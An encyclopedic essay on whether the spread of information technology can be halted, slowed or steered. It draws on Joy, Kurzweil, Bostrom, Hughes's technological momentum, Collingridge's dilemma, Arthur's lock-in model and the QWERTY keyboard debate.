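# Can the momentum of information technology be resisted?

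## The argument that information technology cannot be resisted

Information technology comprises the computers, programs and networks people use to store, process and send information. Over several decades it spread from a few laboratories into offices, homes and pockets, and no government or company planned the whole process. Many people infer that nobody could have stopped it either. On this view, engineers, firms and users each take small steps that benefit them, and the money, skills and habits that build up around the technology leave no one able to resist the combined effect. People now use the same reasoning in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) to argue that attempts at restraint will fail.

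The view resembles technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. But it assumes less, because it does not require technology to have its own logic of development. People pursuing ordinary advantages are enough to give computing momentum. Evidence against determinism therefore does not refute the argument.

### The premises

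The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress in information technology is the sum of many small acts of invention, purchase and daily use.
2. Each act benefits the person who performs it.
3. Capital, skills and habits accumulate around the results.
4. No actor can stop all the others.

Therefore society can neither slow nor steer the whole.

The history of the text editor vi illustrates premise 1. Bill Joy wrote vi and some other tools as a graduate student at Berkeley, and sent copies to people who had similar small computers. The tools grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted it that he never finished his doctorate, and he went to work for DARPA, the American defence research agency, putting the system on the internet. Joy (2000) tells this story as autobiography in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Earlier in the essay, he writes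 that in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger.

An example of premise 2 is someone who saves an evening a month by moving her household accounts from a notebook to a spreadsheet. She needs no opinion about the future of computing to benefit. The premise covers only her own gain, under existing prices, laws and customs. It can hold even if her choice harms other people or she regrets the situation that made it worthwhile. For instance, someone may gain from joining a social network because her friends are on it, and still wish that none of them were.

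Premise 3 concerns what the acts leave behind. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid observed in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser, and the Game Boy, a pocket games console, were so common that an owner in difficulty rarely had to look far for advice. A better device from a newcomer would have started without those helpers. The historian Thomas Hughes called the general pattern technological momentum, in which a technical system grows harder to change as capital, skills and interests gather around it. Economists call it lock-in when adopters keep choosing a technology because others have.

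In the extreme case, people cannot resist technology because they depend on it. Joy quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

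Premise 4 applies to a programmer who regrets a program and deletes it from her website, because the copies on other people's machines still run. Joy notes that ideas, unlike uranium, do not need mining and refining, and that anyone can copy them. A company that withdraws a popular application is in much the same position if its customers move to a rival.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 4 is about individual actors, but a society can also act through laws, treaties, technical standards and public purchasing. A defender of the argument must also show that coordination fails, which is a political claim that needs its own evidence. Furthermore, showing that a technology cannot be stopped does not show that it cannot be slowed. A tax that halves a device's sales does not stop anyone, but it may change how quickly the device improves.

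### Four meanings of resisting

Much of the disagreement arises because "resist" can mean halting a technology, slowing it, steering it or declining to use it. One person, firm or country can do any of these unilaterally, or many can coordinate by following a common rule, and the chances of success differ from case to case.

| Meaning | Example in computing | One actor alone | Many actors together |
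|---|---|---|---|
| Halting: development or use ends | No firm anywhere makes a certain kind of program | Fails if others have the means and a motive to continue | Requires near-universal compliance and a way to detect cheating |
| Slowing: the technology arrives later | A new generation of chips comes out years late | Works if the actor controls something that the others need | Can work with imperfect compliance |
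| Steering: other designs come first | Security features reach the market before the products that need them | Open to a large buyer, funder or standard-setter | Requires agreement on which designs are better |
| Declining to use | A family does without smartphones | Open to most people, at a personal cost | The cost to each falls as more people join |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to accepting the momentum argument that technology cannot be halted, but he rejected the claim that it cannot be slowed or steered. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes and disputes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. This applied to a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and to technologies that require neither rare materials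 nor large manufacturing plants. He thought people could still affect the rate of development and perhaps the sequence, so he proposed differential technological development, which meant delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, considers him too pessimistic even about bans. Locks on a house are worth having even though they won't keep out a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that some kinds of nuclear technology never appeared, or came much later, because opposition made them expensive, even without a direct ban. If so, commercial potential depends partly on public sentiment, and politics can change the condition that premise 2 describes.

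He also points to ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China in 2018, and similar restrictions were in force in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade. This evidence is informal, but if the guess is roughly right, one government can delay another's progress without its consent. The case doesn't meet Bostrom's conditions, because making advanced chips requires large and unusual plants.

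Even if momentum were no obstacle and planners could set the order of inventions at will, they would still have to know which order is safer. Nielsen found some well-informed people who were certain that brain–computer interfaces are a defensive technology, and others who were equally certain that they are an offensive one.

A technology that cannot be halted might still be slowed. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, holds that people cannot stave off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but can delay it to 2040 to give the world time to prepare. The delay would depend on a deal between the United States and China. Faster, Please!'s newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* likened the plan to the calls for a pause in early 2023 and suggested that an absurd premise discredits the whole scenario, though its objection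 was not so much to the technological mechanism. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the two governments would cooperate, and premises 1 to 3 have little bearing on that question.

### The exchange of 2000

The dispute over computing and AI took much of its present shape in 2000. Joy, by then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published his essay in the April issue of *Wired*, which had celebrated digital technology for most of a decade. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

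Joy accepted much of the argument for momentum. The physicists of the Manhattan Project kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's surrender, though their original reason was gone. He thought the most likely explanation was the momentum that had built up, with the first test so near. Without a war, his own generation was driven by "our habits, our desires, our economic system" and a competitive need to know. Yet he did not think it was too late to change course. The United States had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, it reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. Ease of copying is usually given as a reason that restraint is futile, but in this case it was a reason for the leading country not to do the work. This reasoning depends on being in the lead, because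 a country gains less by abstaining if its rivals can make the discovery on their own.

Joy expected his three technologies to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Civil and military nuclear work had been reasonably easy to separate, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. With commercial technologies, inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private firms, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He thought the problem was difficult but solvable, though his proposals were sketchy. He suggested new protection for intellectual property and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report it.

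The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied in October with *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation across all technology, and that "myriad projects with diverse goals" pursue it, so there is no central effort to shut down. In his view, competition makes continued technological advance an economic imperative, and giving it up would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations. If governments abandoned broad fields anyway, he argued, the work would move underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly of the expertise.

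Kurzweil's points about money and about the underground are in tension. If profit drives the many projects, then work that has lost its investors, customers and open laboratories should slow down. His worry about who would remain in the field may still be justified, but even if that makes a ban dangerous, the ban could still slow the work.

Kurzweil did accept some relinquishment. He backed the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that engineers give up building physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment. He also favoured a design in which replicating devices must get their instructions from a secure central server. He wrote that he and Joy differed over the "granularity" of relinquishment that is feasible and desirable. Kurzweil thus applied the momentum argument in full to halting whole fields, but assumed that engineers and regulators could steer the choice between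 designs.

Brown and Duguid had answered Joy in April, half a year before Kurzweil did, but their criticism applies to both men. They argued that enthusiasts and pessimists alike have tunnel vision about technology and leave out the governments, courts, movements, markets and professions that redirect it. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) recalled that experts as late as 1974 expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. The actual number was about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s but soon met boycotts, lawsuits and regulation. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other crops. Premise 2 requires that an act benefit the person who performs it, but whether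 it does can depend on how everyone else responds.

They also gave an example from computing. Forecasters expected the internet to free workers from large organisations, yet the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first fall over any five-year span since 1960. This counts against determinism more than against momentum, because the internet kept spreading even though one of its predicted effects did not appear. Michael Dertouzos, who led the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science, drew a similar distinction in a magazine exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He wrote that the number of transistors on a chip may grow exponentially, but that exponential change does not extend to the people who use them.

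The nuclear and agricultural cases are better evidence that a technology can be slowed, though power stations and fields are easier to see and regulate than software. Brown and Duguid also relied on a technical obstacle, judging computer science to be almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability or linguistic competence of a five-year-old. That judgement is out of date now that programs learn from data and converse fluently. Their case now rests on its social claims, which are that institutions can delay a technology, that delay is useful where speed is part of the danger, and that a warning such as Joy's may prompt people to prevent what it predicts.

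### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) later gave the idea of inevitability an exact form in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

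Bostrom limits his claim to "important basic" capabilities, which might include the ability to send text across the world in an instant, but hardly any particular e-mail program. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a looser version that extends to every technological capability the laws of physics allow. Bostrom compares research to sand poured into a large box. How the sand is poured decides where the piles rise and how fast, but if the pouring goes on, the box fills. Likewise, a capability that nobody prioritizes will come in the end, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

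According to the conjecture, continued effort will eventually give people every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, but there is no limit on how long this could take. Restraint could postpone a capability by 5 or 500 years, and the conjecture could still be true. The conjecture also doesn't fix the order in which capabilities arrive. A dangerous capability could come before or after a defence against it, and people might survive one sequence but not the other.

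Bostrom states these limits himself. He writes that the results of completion may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on the laws and cultures around them, and on chance, and that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. He also allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. So a person can accept the conjecture and still favour slowing, steering or declining to use a technology.

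Only a permanent halt conflicts with the conjecture. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if some possible capability were too difficult for even an indefinitely long effort, or if people never developed a capability that they could have developed, although research in general continued. A successful permanent relinquishment would be an example of the second case, so citing the conjecture as proof that relinquishment must fail assumes the point in dispute. The independent support for the conjecture is Bostrom's observation that general progress makes neglected routes easier. If that is right, a permanent ban becomes harder to keep as surrounding knowledge improves, but a delay of several decades may still be possible.

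## How large technical systems gain and lose momentum

The third premise, that capital, skills and habits accumulate around a technology, is a historical claim, and Thomas Hughes did most to develop it. He wrote about petrol made from coal, electric power and other large systems between 1969 and 1994, and his position shifted over that time. In the first paper he comes close to treating technology as a force that drives a company, but in the last essay he insists that momentum "is not irresistible". Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traces the change text by text.

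### Mass, velocity and direction

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, Hughes shifted the idea of momentum from single technologies to whole systems. His systems include the organisations that build, finance, run and regulate the machines, so an electricity system includes banks, utilities and engineering schools as well as generators. In his comparison with physics, a system's mass is its machines and structures, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. People whose skills suit the system add to its momentum.

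Large technical systems persist partly for financial reasons. Suppose a plant cost $100 million and earns $3 million a year more than it costs to run. Few investors would build it for that return, but the owner would lose $3 million a year by closing it, so it stays open. Its engineers also have a reason to stay if their training is worth less elsewhere. Large structures also attract new projects. Hughes's example was the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which over time attracted plans that suited it.

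Hughes thought that systems pass through overlapping phases. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, summarise these as invention, transfer to new places, growth, momentum and style (the local character that a system takes from geography, law and culture). During growth, improving one part tends to expose a weakness in another. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how iron hulls and electric motors improved ships but disturbed their magnetic compasses, while longer-range guns made compass errors more serious. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism, and arms-race spending supported their work.

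Hughes called a lagging component of this kind a reverse salient, after the military term for a section of a front that has fallen back. Once engineers correct it, the rest of the system can expand until some other part lags. Engineers therefore always have another problem to solve, and the system can grow without anyone planning the whole, much as premise 1 describes.

Momentum also narrows the options managers will consider. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, Hughes said that large corporations favour inventions that correct reverse salients, and that industry often rejects those that would start a new system. He knew an inventor whose corporation encouraged him to leave and paid for his independent workshop, to get him away from its bureaucracy. A system with high momentum may therefore be harder to redirect than to slow, because a fall in demand can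 slow it while its staff keep working towards the same goals.

### Petrol from coal

In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, the German chemical company IG Farben agreed to supply the government with petrol made from coal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later based a conspiracy charge on the contract, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. According to Shields, Hughes accepted in a 1969 paper that some managers may have collaborated with the Nazis, but also looked for a cause of the contract in the company's previous twenty years.

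During the First World War, BASF, which later became part of IG Farben, made ammonia by the high-pressure Haber–Bosch process. This left the firm with expensive plant, and with chemists and engineers who had learned to solve the problems of high-pressure processes and wanted new ones. Hughes called the resulting pressures the drive to produce and the drive to create. Hydrogenation, which turns coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen, suited both. Germany had abundant coal and no crude oil of its own, and motor traffic was increasing. Stranges (1984) notes in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* that liquid fuel also burned more cleanly than coal and held more energy.

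IG Farben built a hydrogenation plant at Leuna in 1926. By late 1929 Leuna was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year, which disappointed the executives, and by 1931 100,000 tons. Meanwhile the Depression ruined the market. The company had a huge plant, a specialised staff and too few buyers, and the new government wanted fuel for a mechanised army. In Hughes's interpretation, IG Farben cooperated with it to keep Leuna running.

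The case shows how accumulated plant and skill can change what a company wants. It is weaker evidence that momentum overrides the choices of people outside the company, because Leuna needed a customer. A government with no plans for war could have refused the contract, and the plant might have closed. A single case also cannot separate momentum from a desire for profit or sympathy with the regime, since any of these could have led the managers to sign.

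### Young systems and mature ones

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single electricity system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London, by Hughes's count, had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, running at 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light the office and read at home. London's supply was fragmented because a series of laws, starting in 1882, kept it within the boundaries of local governments, many of which dated from the Middle Ages. British physics and engineering were not behind those of Germany or the United States. Electrical engineers protested that only economic considerations should limit their systems.

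This left Londoners with expensive power, and they used little of it. According to the essay *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, it also impeded the city's industrial development while Chicago's output grew rapidly. But Parliament did slow a very useful technology and change its design, in a country with every technical means to go faster. Parliament did not halt electrification, and there is little sign that it wanted to.

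Parliament had acted while the system was young. Hughes argued in his 1994 essay that this is when society shapes a system, and that the system shapes society once it matures. EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities, was at first mostly a product of its surroundings, but influenced them more as it grew. One reason for such a reversal is that systems absorb the parts of their environment that once constrained them, which leaves fewer outsiders able to resist. The essay *Momentum* observes that large companies buy up their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions.

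### What breaks momentum

Even so, Hughes thought that a sufficiently large event could break a mature system, and that the Great Depression had broken EBASCO. In *American Genesis* (1989) he wrote that petrol shortages changed the design of cars, the accident at Three Mile Island set back nuclear power, and the Challenger explosion sidetracked the American crewed spaceflight programme. Pressure can also be more gradual, as when carmakers had to respond to public demands for lower pollution and better mileage.

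Sovacool and colleagues add three later phases to Hughes's scheme. In reconfiguration, a system's managers adapt it and mostly keep control. In contestation, other groups challenge their control, slowly or after a sudden crisis. In decline, the system shrinks or its service deteriorates. A system can move back and forth between these phases, and many never reach decline.

In the 1970s and 1980s, large corporate customers and data-processing companies in Britain and the United States pressed for deregulation of the telephone networks, and a coalition of telephone companies, equipment suppliers and trade unions opposed them. Mobile telephony and internet services then grew up beside the old hierarchical network, producing a hybrid with several competing operators. Organised users had helped change the direction of information technology itself. However, they wanted more and cheaper technology,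 so the case is weak evidence about the prospects of people who want less.

A crisis can quickly change a large technical system, as happened on Britain's railways. On 17 October 2000 a broken rail caused a fatal accident at Hatfield, and the operators imposed emergency speed limits at 81 sites that day. By the end of November inspectors had found cracked rails at 3,400 sites, 850 of which had speed limits. The accident led to a restructuring of the industry's institutions and finances, but the trains kept running and nobody proposed abandoning them.

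In 1914 electric trams provided all public transport in American cities, but by 1937 only 4 per cent of cities with public transport relied on trams alone, and half relied on buses alone. Car ownership there rose from 8.1 million to 23.1 million between 1920 and 1929. British coal production fell from 44 million tons in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, at the end of a much longer decline. The London smog of 1952, the Clean Air Acts, hostile governments and cheaper fuels all contributed to that longer decline.

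Trams lost to a competitor that offered passengers more speed and comfort, so their decline is hardly an example of restraint. Coal is a better precedent because law and public opinion helped to push it out, but gas, oil and nuclear power were available to replace it. A technology with no substitute would be harder to give up. Sovacool and colleagues conclude that fully established systems rarely decline completely or give way to others. They chose their cases to illustrate the phases, so the cases cannot show how often each phase occurs.

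They also correct the comparison with physics. A moving body needs no push to keep going, but a technical system continues only because those who benefit from it keep spending money and effort on it. For example, Eskom, South Africa's state electricity monopoly, delayed contracts with independent producers even as bid prices for solar and wind power fell by more than half in three years. Opponents of such a system may therefore be able to restrain it, at least partly, by cutting off the resources that maintain it.

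Hughes preferred to illustrate momentum with examples rather than define it, so it is easy to argue in a circle, inferring that a system had high momentum because it survived and then explaining its survival by its momentum. Shields suggests recording a "momentum profile" instead, which compares a system with others and with its own past and lists the forces that act on it. An analyst who did this before the outcome was known could test whether high momentum predicts survival.

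The other weakness is that Hughes's main cases had managers. Shields also studied how water suppliers, engineers, manufacturers and local governments built up American cities' protection against great fires with nobody in charge, and he found momentum much harder to see there. A company's chip factories and data centres resemble Hughes's power systems, but the spread of a freely copied program does not, and the argument that computing is irresistible depends heavily on that kind of spread.

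### Autonomous technology and social construction

Hughes placed himself between writers who regard technology as autonomous and those who regard it as a social product. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued for the first view in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*. He wrote about technique, his term for any method that people adopt for its efficiency, whether in administration, advertising or engineering. Ellul argued that once someone shows that one method produces more than another for the same effort, there is nothing left to deliberate about, and that anyone who declines the better method falls behind those who adopt it. He accepted premise 1, and added that each new method creates problems that call for further methods.

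In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their purposes to suit the equipment they already have. IG Farben's search for a use for Leuna fits this description well. Winner also noted that a complex technology needs many other things to work. People who adopt the car soon need roads, refineries, insurance and traffic police, and may never make a separate decision about the whole system. He did not conclude that people are helpless, and suggested, among other things, that they disconnect from a system for a time to find out how much they depend on it.

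Social constructivists deny that efficiency can settle such choices. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle of the late nineteenth century, when racers, tourists, women and elderly men needed it to solve different problems. A design that suited one group could be useless to another, and the relative power of the groups decided which designs survived. The first component of their theory, according to *The Social Construction of Technology*, is interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can understand the same object in different ways. Hughes gives a parallel from the Manhattan Project, where DuPont engineers generally wanted to cool the plutonium reactors with gas, the physicist Eugene Wigner recommended water, and his colleague Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth. Each judged the best method by his own training and experience.

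If people don't agree on what "best" means, the best technique can't be chosen automatically, as Ellul claims it is. But his argument remains strong where everyone uses the same measure. Buyers of computing power largely agree that cheaper calculation is better, whereas the users, advertisers and owners of a social network want different things from it. The bicycle study explains which bicycle won, but not whether society could have done without bicycles. Constructivism therefore supports the claim that society can steer a technology much better than the claim that society can halt it.

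Hughes reconciled the two sides by applying constructivism to a system's early years and determinism to its later ones. Beliefs about technology may complicate this division. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Officials who think a young system is already unstoppable may not try to shape it while they can.

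### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty for policy in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

The history of the car follows this course. *Momentum* describes how the French car industry began with small numbers of luxury vehicles and racing cars, which gave little reason for concern, and grew to involve about a fifth of the French economy. In the United States, people built distant suburbs that relied on cars and dismantled public transport, so those who later preferred buses and trams found it hard to switch. Economists call this path dependence, and Brian Arthur's model of adoption is one mathematical version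 of it.

Early action can still be worthwhile despite the dilemma. Suppose that officials see one chance in ten that a feature will prove harmful, and that removing it costs $1 million now or $20 million in ten years. Waiting costs $2 million on average, even without counting the harm in the meantime, so removing the feature now is cheaper although the harm will probably never appear. But if the danger could come from any one of ten features, and officials cannot tell which, they would have to spend $10 million now to avoid the same expected cost of $2 million. They would need to know which feature to remove, and they cannot learn that from a general warning that the technology is dangerous.

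Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended that decision-makers keep technologies easy to correct by preferring options they can reverse cheaply and by watching for errors. *Momentum* proposes that developing countries study the results of a technology elsewhere before they commit themselves. This advice is useful to a country deciding about cars or airlines, but it helps much less with a technology that reaches most countries at about the same time, as a new computer program may.

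### Selection by competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has offered a different reason why free choices might lead to a fixed outcome, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. In a hypothetical group of ten neighbouring states, each is free to adopt or refuse a technology that makes an army much stronger, and five refuse. Over the next century, some of the five lose wars to their neighbours, and the others adopt the technology out of fear. Every surviving state then has it, although each made a real choice. The same process can affect firms that choose a more expensive way of making their product.

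This mechanism requires no foresight, unlike formal models of races, in which developers speed up because they expect their rivals to. Nor does it require the accumulation of capital and skill that Hughes describes, since competition could favour a technology that has no established interests behind it. It can also explain why the German government supported hydrogenation, which momentum leaves open. Momentum may account for IG Farben's wish for a customer, but the government became that customer because its military planners expected a war of tanks, lorries and aircraft. The hydrogenation works later kept Germany fighting, according to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*.

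Dafoe claims that the mechanism works only under certain conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one cabinet or one laboratory will find argument, accident and choice, while one who compares many societies over a long period may find that they converge. Military or economic competition must also be strong enough that those who choose badly suffer for it. The reasoning also implies that the technology must give a substantial advantage, and that selection will have little effect on features that make nobody richer or stronger. Dafoe therefore leaves room for constructivist explanations, and treats both them and his own as special cases of a wider theory of selection among technologies. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad have used historical data to test a related claim about international competition.

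A constructivist can object that the competitors help decide what counts as strength. Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance, which Hughes summarises, found that Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy partly because accuracy was the problem it was equipped to solve. Other laboratories put reliability and cost first. Military aims influenced the missiles, whose accuracy influenced those aims in turn. If so, competition selects technologies by a standard that the winning technologies have helped set, and a different standard might have produced different missiles.

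Selection is also slow and error-prone. Britain put up with an inferior electricity supply for many years without losing its independence. According to the Science History Institute, the V-2 rocket seriously set back Germany's own war economy, so even a state in a desperate war may choose a weak technology. Such errors are consistent with Dafoe's argument, since he expects states to suffer for bad choices under competition, not to avoid them. But they suggest that a state can depart from the most powerful technology for years or decades before it suffers the full consequences. How severe those are depends on what its rivals do, so competitive selection is a stronger argument against one country abstaining alone than against restraint that its main competitors share.

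## Increasing returns and lock-in

Hughes found momentum mainly in systems that companies and governments managed. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) showed how a similar rigidity can arise without management or coordination. He imagined an island where many people get their first cars at about the same time. The drivers don't care which side of the road they use, but once chance puts more cars on one side, the others have a strong reason to join them. Soon everyone drives on that side, even though nobody chose it for the island and it may not be the better side.

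Driving on a particular side of the road has increasing returns, which means that it becomes more attractive as more people do it. Some technologies have this property because their makers learn from experience, as aircraft designers did once supersonic planes were flying. Others have it because users benefit when other people use the same technology. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a line if connecting lines use it too.

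### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must take A or B when her old equipment wears out. Half of them are of type R and would choose A if nobody had adopted either. The other half are of type S and would choose B. The model became widely known through Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the payoffs are:

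| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are what each type gets from each technology alone, while r and s are what each type gains from every earlier adoption. Type R switches to B when nB − nA exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Type S switches to A when nA − nB exceeds (bS − aS)/s. Beyond either threshold, lock-in occurs because both types choose the same technology and every new adopter widens its lead.

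Suppose a type R adopter gets 10 from A and 8 from B, plus 0.5 for each earlier adopter of the one she chooses. Her threshold is (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4, so she chooses B once it leads by more than 4 adopters. If B has 12 adopters and A has 7, B is worth 14 to her and A is worth 13.5. She chooses B, although she would prefer A if both had the same number of adopters.

Now suppose type S has the opposite preferences, getting 10 from B and 8 from A, and that anyone who is indifferent follows her own taste. The market then behaves like a coin-tossing game that ends when one side is five ahead, which takes 25 adopters on average. Each technology has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew every preference and payoff, but not the order in which adopters arrived, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one.

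This result depends on returns that keep rising. If users after the third added no benefit, B would never be worth more than 9.5 to a type R adopter, and the two technologies could share the market indefinitely. Some technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so other sources of electricity can compete. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton.

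### The cost of changing course

When B leads by 5, a subsidy just above 0.5 is enough to win a type R adopter back to A. When B leads by 20, it takes just above 8. But each adopter won back reduces the lead by only one. To bring a lead of 20 down to 4, where type R adopters no longer prefer B, a government would have to win the next 16 adopters. Even if all of them were type R, the subsidies would total just over 68, and each type S adopter among them would add 4. Undoing a lead of 20 would therefore cost more than a hundred times as much as undoing a lead of 5, though the lead is only four times as large.

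The model thus offers a mechanism for one half of Collingridge's dilemma, that changing a technology becomes more expensive as it spreads. A government might want two such technologies to coexist, as with road and rail freight. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, while a large one may drive out the winner.

Arthur thought a government with a clear favourite should help it at the start, when small events can still affect the outcome. In the example, a public agency that bought the first three units of A would raise A's chance of taking the market from 50 to 80 per cent, but three purchases made when B was 20 ahead would change nothing. A single buyer of modest means can therefore sometimes steer the outcome, contrary to the momentum argument's conclusion, but only while the lead is small. Arthur also warned that a technology's eventual returns may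 be hard to judge, and that trying out many unknown technologies is expensive.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known historical case is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington took over its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon offered typewriters without type bars, some of which had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row. Those letters are enough to write over 70 per cent of English words.

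Touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Typists had a reason to learn the layout most offices owned, and offices had a reason to buy the one most typists knew. A manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

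David believed that the industry had settled on the wrong system. His main evidence was a claim about US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. Retraining typists on it supposedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found a copy of the Navy report in a Vermont farmhouse, and their article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes its faults. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who retrained on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.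 Earle Strong, a later researcher, reported that Dvorak, the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies, had run the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the American government. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill. This was a better experiment than the Navy's, but it was small and its subjects already knew QWERTY. It suggests that an office in the 1950s had no reason to switch, either because QWERTY was as good or because its users had too much invested in it. A comparison of the keyboards themselves would need beginners. Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies of hand and finger movements that found differences of only a few per cent,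 so any advantage of Dvorak is probably small.

The QWERTY layout was also not arbitrary. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report how often neighbouring type bars would have had to strike in succession to type Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. QWERTY produced 146 cases in 145,000 words, against 2,358 for Dvorak's layout, so it suited Sholes's machine much better. They conclude that QWERTY should no longer serve as an example of path dependence. Yet Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had found strong support for the view that the layout's course depended on particular historical circumstances. These findings are compatible, because a layout can begin as a good solution and stay in use after the problem it solved has disappeared.

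David's case holds up as an example of persistence, but not of a large loss. Millions of people use an arrangement of keys that Sholes made for type bars, on devices that have none, and the mutual dependence of typists and employers is a plausible reason it spread. Computer users can now change the layout in software for free and need only retrain themselves, yet few do. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that society can become stuck with a seriously harmful technology. David wrote that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

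### Owners and foresight

Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the model. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that economists tend to conflate. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly for reasons that nobody could have known at the time. In the third, people know of a feasible way to do better and still don't take it. They argue that the market has failed only in the third situation, and they knew of no convincing example of it.

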